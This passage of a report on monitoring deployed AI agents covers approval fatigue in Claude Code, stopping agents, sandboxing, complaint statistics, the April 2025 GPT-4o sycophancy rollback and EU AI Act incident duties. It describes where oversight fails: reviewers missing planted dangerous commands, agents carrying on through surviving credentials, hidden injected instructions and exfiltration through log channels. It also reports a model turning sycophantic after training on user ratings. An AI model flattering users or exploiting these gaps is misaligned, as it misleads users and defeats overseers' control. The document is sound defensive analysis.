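These results mostly measure how well rules work against failures already described, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed accounts of the risks in the tests. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the coding and robot cases. In the remaining cases, the generated rules caught 87% of the risky code but missed attempts to delete sensitive files that the examples hadn't mentioned. They caught 71% of the robot's unsafe actions. One generated rule, based on a guideline about unsafe pouring, banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from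 watering a plant.

The bank's own staff would have similar trouble. They could write a rule against refusing anyone whose date of birth differs from the one on the sanctions list, but they might not think of it until a wrongly refused applicant complained. The code would also have to handle ambiguous dates such as 03/04. No formal rule can recognise a misleading refusal letter. The bank could write a rule that sends every refusal letter to a clerk, but it would then depend on the clerk's judgement.

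### What people need in order to oversee a system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework of conditions under which a person can oversee an AI system effectively. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. The paper applies it to four cases, including hiring and air traffic control, but does not test whether it reduces errors. The framework has three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening, which the bank could apply to the clerk as follows.

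| Condition | What it would mean for the clerk |
|---|---|
| The information is available | Her screen shows both dates of birth, not just "sanctions match" |
| She can detect the relevant part | The dates are side by side, and she has time to read them |
| She can interpret it correctly | She knows that a shared name is weak evidence |
| She is able to act | She has the authority, skill and willingness to overrule the agent |
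| The intervention is feasible | She can hold the letter without a long delay or an hour of paperwork |

One unmet condition can make the others useless. A clerk who sees that the dates differ but has to clear 60 files an hour may still approve the refusal. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly instead of questioning it.

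A clerk who reads one file at a time also can't tell whether the agent has started refusing twice as many people with common surnames. The framework therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone like the clerk corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, specialists study results over days or weeks and change the model, its instructions or the workflow. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties and may order changes. The clerk could report a suspicious pattern to the specialists even without the power to fix its cause.

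Adding overseers doesn't necessarily help. In the hiring case, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two people with formal oversight duties. People also struggle to stay alert during long periods of passive watching. They are prone to automation bias, accepting automated recommendations without checking them enough, and they can lose the skills they need to check them. An organisation that ignores these limits can create an illusion of control and leave the clerk to take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. Legally requiring human oversight, as the EU AI Act does, doesn't remove that risk.

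### How often people approve

The most detailed figures on approval come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had risen from the 93% mentioned earlier to 97% by August 2026. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97% of the requests if 97% were safe.

A better test is to insert a dangerous request and see whether people reject it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 13.6% rejected the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's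 classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, and a developer protecting a real project might pay more attention. But fatigue or habit seems more likely than low stakes to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

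*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. As their approval rates rose, they wrote 28% fewer comments. The study argues that this looks more like habit than growing trust, because a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. The study doesn't fully rule out rational trust, because someone with good evidence that an agent is reliable might reasonably spend less time checking its work.

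Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they think it is dangerous. A plan is also easier to judge than one command out of dozens.

The bank faces a similar choice about how to use its clerks' time. Approving all 50,000 daily steps, at ten seconds each, would take them 139 hours. Approving only the final recommendation on each of the 2,000 applications, at 30 seconds each, would take about 17 hours. In the same 17 hours, the clerks could instead spend ten minutes on each of the 100 daily refusals, long enough to compare dates of birth. The bank would then have to rely on automatic screening and random checks to find forged passports among the accepted applications.

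It could also measure its clerks as Anthropic measured the testers, by planting a few files with known errors and counting how many of the errors the clerks catch. The planted files would have to stay separate from real customers, so that a missed error would never lead to a letter or an account.

### Whether fewer approvals mean less oversight

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users do more of this as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rise from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message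 and the point where Claude stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, and argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. Its own staff's use of Claude Code is consistent with that view, as their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

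But users also interrupt for reasons other than noticing an error. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% to users having enough help to continue alone. The rise from 5% to 9% therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

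Some users seem to want fewer permission requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. This is hard to interpret as a move towards more careful intervention, although some of these users may still have watched the agent closely.

Interrupting an agent also works only if the user has time to do it. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and deleting a file or sending an email takes far less. A user who watches closely can stop an agent from spending another ten minutes on the wrong approach, but probably can't stop an email after the agent has decided to send it.

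Interruption can therefore replace approval for actions that are slow or easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, although Claude made the classifications and couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. The bank's proportion is higher, at 4% if one of its agent's 25 steps either opens an account or sends a refusal. The bank could require approval for that step and let the clerks watch the rest. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

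An agent can also stop itself and ask for help. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. In the bank's case, an agent that never noticed the different dates of birth would have no reason to ask about them.

### What a usable stop requires

Stopping a whole system is harder than rejecting one action. Suppose a clerk finds that the agent has refused several people who merely share a name with someone on the sanctions list.

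The clerk needs the authority to stop the agent, or quick access to someone who does. The agent handles 250 applications an hour, so if the fault has raised the rate of serious errors from 0.2% to 2%, each hour of delay adds about five more serious errors. A manager who worries about the backlog may hesitate longer than the clerk would, so the bank should decide in advance who can stop the agent without permission and what evidence they need.

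The bank also needs another way to process applications when it stops the agent. Most banks could not return to fully manual work, since checking every application by hand would take the roughly 42 people estimated earlier. The bank could instead tell new applicants to expect a delay, or return to an earlier version of the agent that it has already tested. It could also stop the agent only from refusing applications and have two people handle those cases while the agent processes the rest. Staff are more likely to use a narrow stop like this because it disrupts less work. They also need to practice the manual process, since people who haven't checked a passport for a year may have become slow or careless.

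Some applications will be half finished when the agent stops. Claude Code's auto mode can also leave work unfinished. Anthropic explains that it ends the process when it reaches its limit on blocked actions and no user is available. A developer can usually discard half-written code, but the bank might be left with an open account that has no spending limit. The bank therefore needs a list of every unfinished application and the last step the agent completed on each.

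The stop will be more useful if the bank can still reverse recent actions. It could hold refusal letters until the next morning and block withdrawals from new accounts for a day. The clerk who discovers the fault at three o'clock could then cancel that day's letters before any were sent. Applicants would wait longer for an answer, and the delay would not help with errors that take months to discover, such as accepting a good forgery.

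Ending the agent's main process may not end everything it started. A second agent, a scheduled job or a request waiting to be retried could carry on if it still had valid credentials, so the bank should also revoke the agent's credentials. This is much easier if the agent has its own, because revoking shared credentials would also stop the other software that uses them. Some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after revocation, so the bank should issue ones that last minutes rather than days.

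The bank could avoid giving the agent credentials at all by having a separate gateway add the login to each permitted request. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox (a closed environment for running an agent) if the credentials never enter it. Staff could also cut off the agent's access in one place, at the gateway, and check its log for any requests that got through afterwards.

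### Whether limited permissions make monitoring unnecessary

Since people miss so many dangerous requests, operators might do better to limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic itself calls approval prompts fallible, notes that any probabilistic defence will miss something, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into containing agents. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, lets the agent write files in its workspace but blocks network access by default. As long as the sandbox works, an agent without network access can't upload a customer's file, even if an attacker has hidden instructions to do so in a document. According to Anthropic's figure, reported by InfoQ (2026), the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

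Limits like this can remove whole categories of failure. If the bank doesn't need credit histories to open basic accounts, it can remove the credit-check tool and stop looking for unauthorised credit checks. The clerks then have fewer alerts to read.

However, the agent can also do harm with the permissions it needs for its job. The wrongful refusal involved looking up a sanctions list and making a recommendation, both of which the bank wanted the agent to do. The bank can't remove the permissions that allow wrongful refusals without preventing correct ones.

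Some limits also depend on monitoring, and more precise limits generally need more information about the agent's past actions. A fixed permission either lets the agent open accounts or doesn't. A rule that lets it open an account only after a successful identity check has to track what has happened on each application, as the rule in AgentSpec does.

Users also tend to loosen permissions, and barriers can fail. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a general tool such as Python, which can run practically any command. Anthropic says that many of its most surprising security failures have involved containment. An operator that doesn't monitor its agents might learn of such a failure only from an outsider.

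Containment can make monitoring harder, though. The news site Forkast reports that the barriers around an agent also stop a company's ordinary security software from monitoring what happens inside, and that compliance teams have complained about this. An operator can have the agent's software send its trace out of the sandbox as it works, but should restrict that channel to the operator's own log server, since a hijacked agent could otherwise use it to send out customers' data.

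## Monitoring by users and affected people

The applicant whom the bank confused with a namesake can recognise the error without a trace or classifier because she knows her own date of birth. Users and affected people often have information like this that neither the provider nor the operator can record. Others can use it only if people have a way to report it, and if someone can tell whether many similar reports come from a fault in the system or from people who complain more than others.

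### What individuals can observe

A user can find out whether an answer worked. If someone asks a chatbot how to restart a boiler, the provider has the question and the reply, but only the user knows whether the boiler came on. A person affected by a decision can often recognise that it rests on false information. Users and affected people may also notice harm that builds up over months, such as a growing reliance on a chatbot for company, which might look harmless in any one conversation.

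Affected people usually see less than users do. With AI scribes, the note-writing tools mentioned earlier, the doctor is the user and can compare the draft with what happened, while the patient, who is the affected person, may never read it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial scribes and found that, after one consultation, two of them had recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. The patient would know that she never had the treatment, but she would have to see the note to report the mistake.

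The bank's applicant may not know the bank used AI, so a form for reporting AI problems would not help her. She can still say the decision is wrong, and the bank can then work out whether the agent, the clerk or the sanctions list caused the error.

### Ratings, complaints and other channels

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are quick to give, but they don't show what was wrong, and people often give them before they have acted on the answer. Written comments are more useful. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, an agent built into clinical records software. Its users left 107 comments in about three months, and the project team linked each one to an investigation and its outcome. In one case, engineers changed a prompt so that the agent would distinguish past medication orders from current ones. In others, the software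 was working as designed, but the clinician had expected something else.

Most users never comment, though. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 50,123 appointments at a large US hospital system where doctors could comment on an AI scribe's notes inside the app. Doctors commented on 467 appointments, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, while one wrote 151 comments. The most common topic among the safety-related comments was medication errors, such as wrong doses, at 18.5%. Sleep medicine came second, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often, so its rank isn't evidence that the scribe was especially bad in that field.

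Doctors may fix an error without reporting it, so the lack of comments on the other 99% of notes isn't evidence that they were correct either. In Fox and colleagues' audit, between 28% and 97% of notes contained a confirmed failure, depending on the standard applied. The audit covered other sites, included invented consultations and used AI models to check the notes, so its figures may not apply to the US hospitals. If even the 28% figure did, about 14,000 of their notes would have contained a failure, roughly 30 times the number of comments.

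Users can also share their *activity histories*, the stored records of their past conversations. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared participants' ChatGPT histories with their scores on a depression questionnaire. People with higher scores used ChatGPT more late at night and returned to mental-health topics month after month. A history can reveal such patterns even if nobody notices and reports them. But the study couldn't establish why people turned to ChatGPT at night, and a history doesn't show what they did after closing the app. Sharing a history also exposes far more private information than making a complaint.

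Complaints and appeals are the main channel for affected people. An appeal can correct one decision without anyone learning from it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the financial company and requires a response. They know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole, although academics have found troubling patterns by analysing them together.

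*Public incident databases* collect cases from many systems, but they mostly contain events that reached the news. A letter refusing one bank customer would probably never appear. The OECD's database, for example, gathers headlines from around the world. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria, and a workshop participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". An entry may also reveal little about how a system behaves. One concerned the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, and the harm was that they used it at all.

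*Flaw disclosure* means telling the provider about a fault, much as security researchers report weaknesses in software. Longpre and colleagues (2025), quoted by Rao and colleagues, note that no central body receives such reports. One workshop participant didn't know whether to report a model's bad behaviour in the same place as an ordinary security weakness. Disclosure is also harder for affected people than for users. The bank's applicant can't rerun the agent that refused her and send the provider the result, as a user could.

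### Auditing by ordinary users

In an algorithm audit, experts usually query a system many times and draw conclusions from its outputs. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, named a less formal practice that users had already taken up. In an everyday audit, people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it, whether or not they understand how it works. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adds that, in the cases Shen and colleagues reviewed, users organised themselves to suggest and test for possible biases. Several people refused by the bank might similarly compare their letters online and discover that they share a surname.

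Users can find faults that experts miss because they bring their own backgrounds and knowledge of particular jobs. But Shen and colleagues chose cases that were already prominent on social media, so their study can't show how often users' efforts to expose faults fail to attract attention. People may ignore a fault if it affects only a few users and doesn't look striking in a screenshot.

Some campaigners have collected evidence more systematically. In 2020 and 2021, the nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to gather reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which pools data on rideshare drivers' pay, had a clearer effect. Its statistics helped drivers organise and contributed to legislation.

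Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a permanent version for AI, called *aggregated individual reporting*. People affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator could be the provider, an operator such as the bank, or an outside body such as a charity. A provider can change the system but may prefer to ignore the results, while a charity may want to act on them but be unable to change the system. The researchers knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

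### Turning complaints into evidence

One wrongful refusal could be a chance error. To find out whether a system harms some groups more than others, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the population. Let $\mu_G$ be group $G$'s share of reports and $\mu_G^0$ its share of everyone who dealt with the system. The administrator picks a factor $\beta$ greater than 1 and tests the hypothesis

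$$H_0: \mu_G < \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

Suppose 20% of the bank's applicants were born abroad and $\beta = 1.5$. The bank tests whether more than 30% of complaints come from these applicants.

So that the bank can check after every complaint, Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend a version that uses an imaginary gambler, like the confidence sequences described earlier. The gambler starts with $W_0 = 1$ and bets that each complaint will come from the group:

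$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t\,(x_t - \beta\mu_G^0)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if complaint $t$ comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The method sets each bet using earlier complaints. Suppose the bank tests $k$ groups and flags a group whenever its $W_t$ reaches $k/\alpha$. If a group's true share is 30% or less, the chance of ever flagging it is at most $\alpha/k$, so the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group is at most $\alpha$.

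With ten groups and $\alpha = 0.1$, the gambler's money has to grow a hundredfold to raise an alarm. If people born abroad make half the complaints and the gambler always bets the maximum, each complaint from them multiplies the money by 1.7 and each other complaint multiplies it by 0.7. One of each multiplies it by 1.19, so the alarm comes after about 53 complaints. The real method takes longer because it starts with a bet of zero and has to learn how much to bet.

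The guarantee depends on knowing each group's share of the population, which the bank could get from its applications. In its basic form, the method also assumes that reports are independent draws from a stable distribution, so an online campaign that produces a hundred complaints in a day could set off a false alarm.

### When some groups complain more than others

The test detects whether a group is over-represented among reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the bank has to assume something about people's willingness to report. Let $\rho$ be the number of reports per case of harm in the whole population, and $\rho_G$ the same ratio within the group. Then

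$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\mu_G / \mu_G^0}{\rho_G / \rho}$$

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group's ratio is at most $b$ times the average, an alarm at $\beta$ means that the relative risk is at least $\beta/b$. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25% and the test raises an alarm at $\beta = 1.75$, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

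If that assumption is wrong, the test can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Suppose people born abroad are wrongly refused no more often than other applicants but are two and a half times as likely to complain when they are. They would make about 38% of the complaints, and the bank would eventually get an alarm. Now suppose they are wrongly refused twice as often but are half as likely to complain. They would make exactly 20% of the complaints, matching their share of applicants, and no number of complaints would be likely to reveal the problem. The 10% limit on false alarms doesn't protect the bank in either case, because it covers only random variation in who reports.

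### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Filing such reports is voluntary for patients but mandatory for manufacturers and health professionals. With $\beta = 2$ and 29 groups defined by age and sex, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most at risk.

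The researchers ran the test years later and already knew to look for myocarditis. Someone running it in early 2021 would have needed a reason to single out myocarditis, which doctors' early case reports might have provided.

The second trial was closer to the bank's situation. It used real lending decisions from 2019 by three of the largest US mortgage lenders, including 183,000 refusals. The harm was refusing someone whose debts were low compared with their income. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated one with three patterns of reporting. The table shows averages over 100 random orderings at $\beta = 1.6$, for the betting test and a faster test whose guarantee is only approximate. The risk shown is for the first group flagged.

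| Who reports | Betting test: reports needed | Relative risk | Faster test: reports needed | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 4,157 | 1.82 | 886 | 1.68 |
| Everyone refused | 2,714 | 1.75 | 586 | 1.69 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 1,688 | 1.71 | 271 | 1.05 |

When most reports came from people whom a lender might reasonably have refused, both tests raised alarms sooner but flagged groups that had suffered less. The groups flagged by the faster test had an average relative risk of only 1.05, barely above normal, while the betting test still flagged groups with a clearly raised risk. However, the simulation covered only reporting that varied with people's finances, and did not test what happens when a badly harmed group does not report.

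The number of reports needed could also be a problem for a smaller lender. The bank refuses about 36,500 people a year. If one in ten complained, it would take almost 14 months to collect the 4,157 complaints the betting test needs. When two groups are equally harmed, the tests find the larger one first, so harm to small groups takes longest to detect. Lowering $\beta$ to 1.2 cuts the betting test's requirement to 638 complaints, but an alarm then rules out only smaller differences in willingness to complain.

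### Finding a problem that nobody has named

These tests need someone to define the harm in advance. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) developed PuLSE, a method for finding new subjects of concern, and applied it to 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. A model learns topics from the posts, and a sequential test raises an alert if a topic's share grows by more than a chosen factor. Another test checks whether the topics still describe new posts well. If they don't, the model learns a new set.

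Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it became more common soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. PuLSE could have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. However, the researchers already knew about the trend when they tested this on past posts. They also warn that Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, so the posts can't show how common such attachment is among all ChatGPT users.

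Usage figures alone might have made the issue look minor, since OpenAI put companionship and social or emotional topics at about 2% of ChatGPT messages. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the forum's complaints about the new model involved emotional attachment or support. Dai, Garcia and colleagues see the gap as some evidence of how much these uses matter to people. It could also arise because people who feel attached to a model are more willing to post about losing it, the same problem as with the bank's complaints.

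### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, the model's results on prepared questions generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version, judging partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

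Ratings may have biased the model as well as the decision to release it. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training, so the model learned to produce answers that people rated highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone whose bad idea has just been praised may click thumbs-up and discover the harm weeks later.

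Users soon noticed problems that the ratings had not revealed, and posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) also mentions support for delusions. The posts included the conversations, so readers could judge the behaviour and try to reproduce it.

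| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the earlier version, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

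The first correction therefore came about two days after the full release, and the complete one about four days after. (The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives the timing for free and paying users.) Dai, Raji and colleagues consider users' posts essential to this outcome. OpenAI says user feedback was one of several signals it was monitoring, so it isn't clear how much longer the company would have taken without the public complaints.

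The correction was unusually easy because the fault affected people with many different uses and produced funny or alarming screenshots, and because OpenAI still had the previous model. By contrast, customers complained for weeks before Anthropic diagnosed the less visible serving faults described earlier. Reddit users were also describing severe mental-health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have fed "spiritual delusions". Many of these cases had gone on for weeks, so they couldn't be fully explained by the April update or fully fixed by reversing it.

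OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to its testers' judgement. An operator that relies on user ratings also risks overlooking such problems. If the bank asked applicants to rate its service, a fraudster who got through with a forged passport would have good reason to rate it highly.

### Who does the work

Reporting takes time, and the benefit often goes to someone else. A doctor who reports a scribe's mistake helps the supplier improve its product but still has to correct the note. In the hospital survey, some doctors described extensive editing as a burden, and even with a comment box in front of them, 88% never used it. A customer refused by a bank may have to find the right address, explain a decision she doesn't understand and prove that she isn't someone else. She may also be short of money or time, or afraid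 of being treated as a suspect.

Relying on complaints can therefore shift the work of monitoring onto people who have little power over the system, and miss those who can't do it. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite research showing that different groups report different kinds of problems at different rates. Mozilla's finding about YouTube shows that an English-only reporting form would have missed many of the people who were worst affected.

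The same researchers argue that people nevertheless deserve a say in how consequential systems treat them, and they compare this to citizens' continuing consent to a government. Removing the complaints form would save the applicant some effort, but she would still be refused. It is unfair when an organisation uses complaints as a cheap substitute for its own checks. Paying people for reports that prove correct would compensate some of them but could also attract false reports. Independent groups can take on part of the work, but their funding is often uncertain. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists.

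The bank could ask applicants for only the facts it lacks. For example, its refusal letter could include the date of birth on the sanctions record and the question "Is this you?" The applicant could answer in seconds and leave the investigation to staff. The bank could also phone ten randomly chosen refused applicants a day, in a language they speak, which would take under two hours at ten minutes a call. After several months, it could roughly estimate how many wrongly refused people in each large group never complain, instead of guessing $b$. Staff would still have to check the answers against documents, because some of the people called would be fraudsters claiming to be honest.

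## How operators, providers and regulators pass information to each other

Suppose the bank learns from its phone calls and complaints that its agent has been refusing people with surnames common in one ethnic minority. The bank can correct its own decisions, but only the supplier can warn any other banks it sold the same agent to, and a regulator may not find out until someone reports the problem. The EU AI Act sets out who must tell whom, although most of its rules for operators don't apply yet.

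### Whether the Act covers the bank's agent

The monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which are either used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or tied to products, such as lifts and medical devices, under the laws listed in Annex I. Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, and it leaves out biometric systems that only confirm a person's identity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with this year's changes marked.

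An agent that only checks passports and a sanctions list might therefore not be high-risk. In that case, the duties below would not protect the applicant whom the agent mistook for someone with the same name. The agent would be covered if the bank also used the credit history from step 18 to decide whether an applicant is creditworthy enough for an account with an overdraft.

The rest of this example assumes that it does, and that the bank bought the finished agent from a software vendor instead of building it. The vendor is then the provider, the bank is the operator, and the model company supplies a component to the vendor.

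### The chain of duties

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that state the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people monitor the system, override it and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |
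| 26(5) | Operator | Monitoring the system, suspending it if it presents a risk, and reporting serious incidents |
| 26(6) | Operator | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collecting and analysing data on performance after the sale |
| 73 | Provider | Reporting serious incidents to the authorities |

The provider's work before the sale largely determines what the operator can do afterwards. The bank's clerk can't stop the agent if the vendor gave her no way to, and the bank can't keep logs that the agent never produces.

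Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a credit system, the Act lists only the purposes logging must serve, such as identifying risks and supporting later monitoring. The vendor therefore has to decide whether those purposes require recording an applicant's date of birth.

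Operators can also choose whether to share some of their information with providers. Under Article 72, the vendor must analyse relevant data that operators "may" provide. The bank has to inform the vendor "where relevant", but the Act doesn't require it to send, say, a monthly table of refusals and successful complaints. A vendor with 50 customers might receive useful figures from only a few.

### One incident from detection to regulator

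The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Systematically refusing people from an ethnic minority would probably qualify as a breach of EU law against discrimination, though one mistaken refusal might not.

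Financial firms already report major computer failures under another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that an incident involving an AI system in financial services needs an additional report under the AI Act only when it affects fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan approvals. The surname fault would need that report, but a long outage of the agent probably would not.

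The timetable below combines the Act's deadlines with the draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025. It assumes that the operator's duties have begun.

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The bank's staff confirm the pattern, so the bank is aware of the incident |
| By day 1 | The bank informs the vendor first, then the authority |
| Within 24 hours of that | If the vendor hasn't answered, its reporting duties pass to the bank |
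| By day 2 | The vendor reports, if the fault is a "widespread infringement" |
| By day 15 | The vendor reports in all other cases like this one |
| Within 7 days of the report | The authority takes appropriate measures |

The Act requires operators to inform the provider "immediately" but doesn't itself set the 24-hour limits. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that "immediately" is interpreted in the draft as within 24 hours. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), by another law firm, Freshfields, describes the transfer of duties when a provider doesn't respond. According to the European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to issue guidance on incident reporting in 2026. That guidance could change these limits.

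The vendor must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the agent and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. The 15 days can start when the bank becomes aware of the incident, so if the bank spends ten days on an internal review before telling the vendor, the vendor may have only five days left. If the vendor can't finish its investigation in time, it can send an incomplete report first. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate boxes for the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company became aware that it was reportable. A regulator could use these dates to see where delays occurred.

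The two-day deadline for widespread infringements is harder to apply. These are, roughly, breaches that harm people in several EU countries. The bank may know only about its own customers in one country, while the vendor knows which other banks use the agent but not whom those banks have wrongly refused. They would have to exchange information to learn which deadline applies, and that could easily take the full two days. Deaths have a separate ten-day limit.

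After reporting, the vendor has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must not change the agent in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes before telling the authorities. A hurried fix could destroy evidence, so it would be safer for the bank to stop the agent from refusing people and leave the software as it is. The evidence could still be lost if the model company, which isn't the agent's provider, replaced the model during the investigation.

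### Which regulator receives the report

For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. The supervisor must notify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights and immediately tell the Commission. If the bank belongs to the euro area's joint supervision system, the supervisor should also tell the European Central Bank anything that might matter to it.

Under this year's amendments, when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company and receives its incident reports instead. An exception covers systems that financial institutions provide, but not every system they use. If the bank bought its agent directly from the model company, the model company would report to the AI Office and the bank would inform its own supervisor.

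The AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company had its representative in Ireland, the information would go to an Irish authority, even if the bank and all the refused applicants were in Italy. The Italian supervisor would still receive the bank's report, so the operator's report does more than duplicate the provider's.

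### Two weak points

The European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces the operator's duties in full. The first weak point is that operators must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. Suppose the vendor instructs the bank to check overall accuracy once a month. If 2% of applicants have one of the affected surnames and the agent wrongly refuses a tenth of them, it makes four extra errors a day. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, so the bank could follow the instructions and not notice the errors.

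The Act requires the instructions to describe the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and the provider may not be able to predict which groups matter at a particular bank. The bank is better placed to choose the tests because it has the applicants' names and complaints, but under the Act the provider's choice is the starting point.

The Act allows the bank to do more. If the bank has reason to think that using the agent according to the instructions may present a risk, it must inform the vendor and the authority and suspend the agent. But an operator that runs only the prescribed checks will find fewer reasons to act. Under a special rule, banks count as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with financial law on internal governance, so the amount of monitoring expected of them depends on how their supervisor applies that law to an AI agent.

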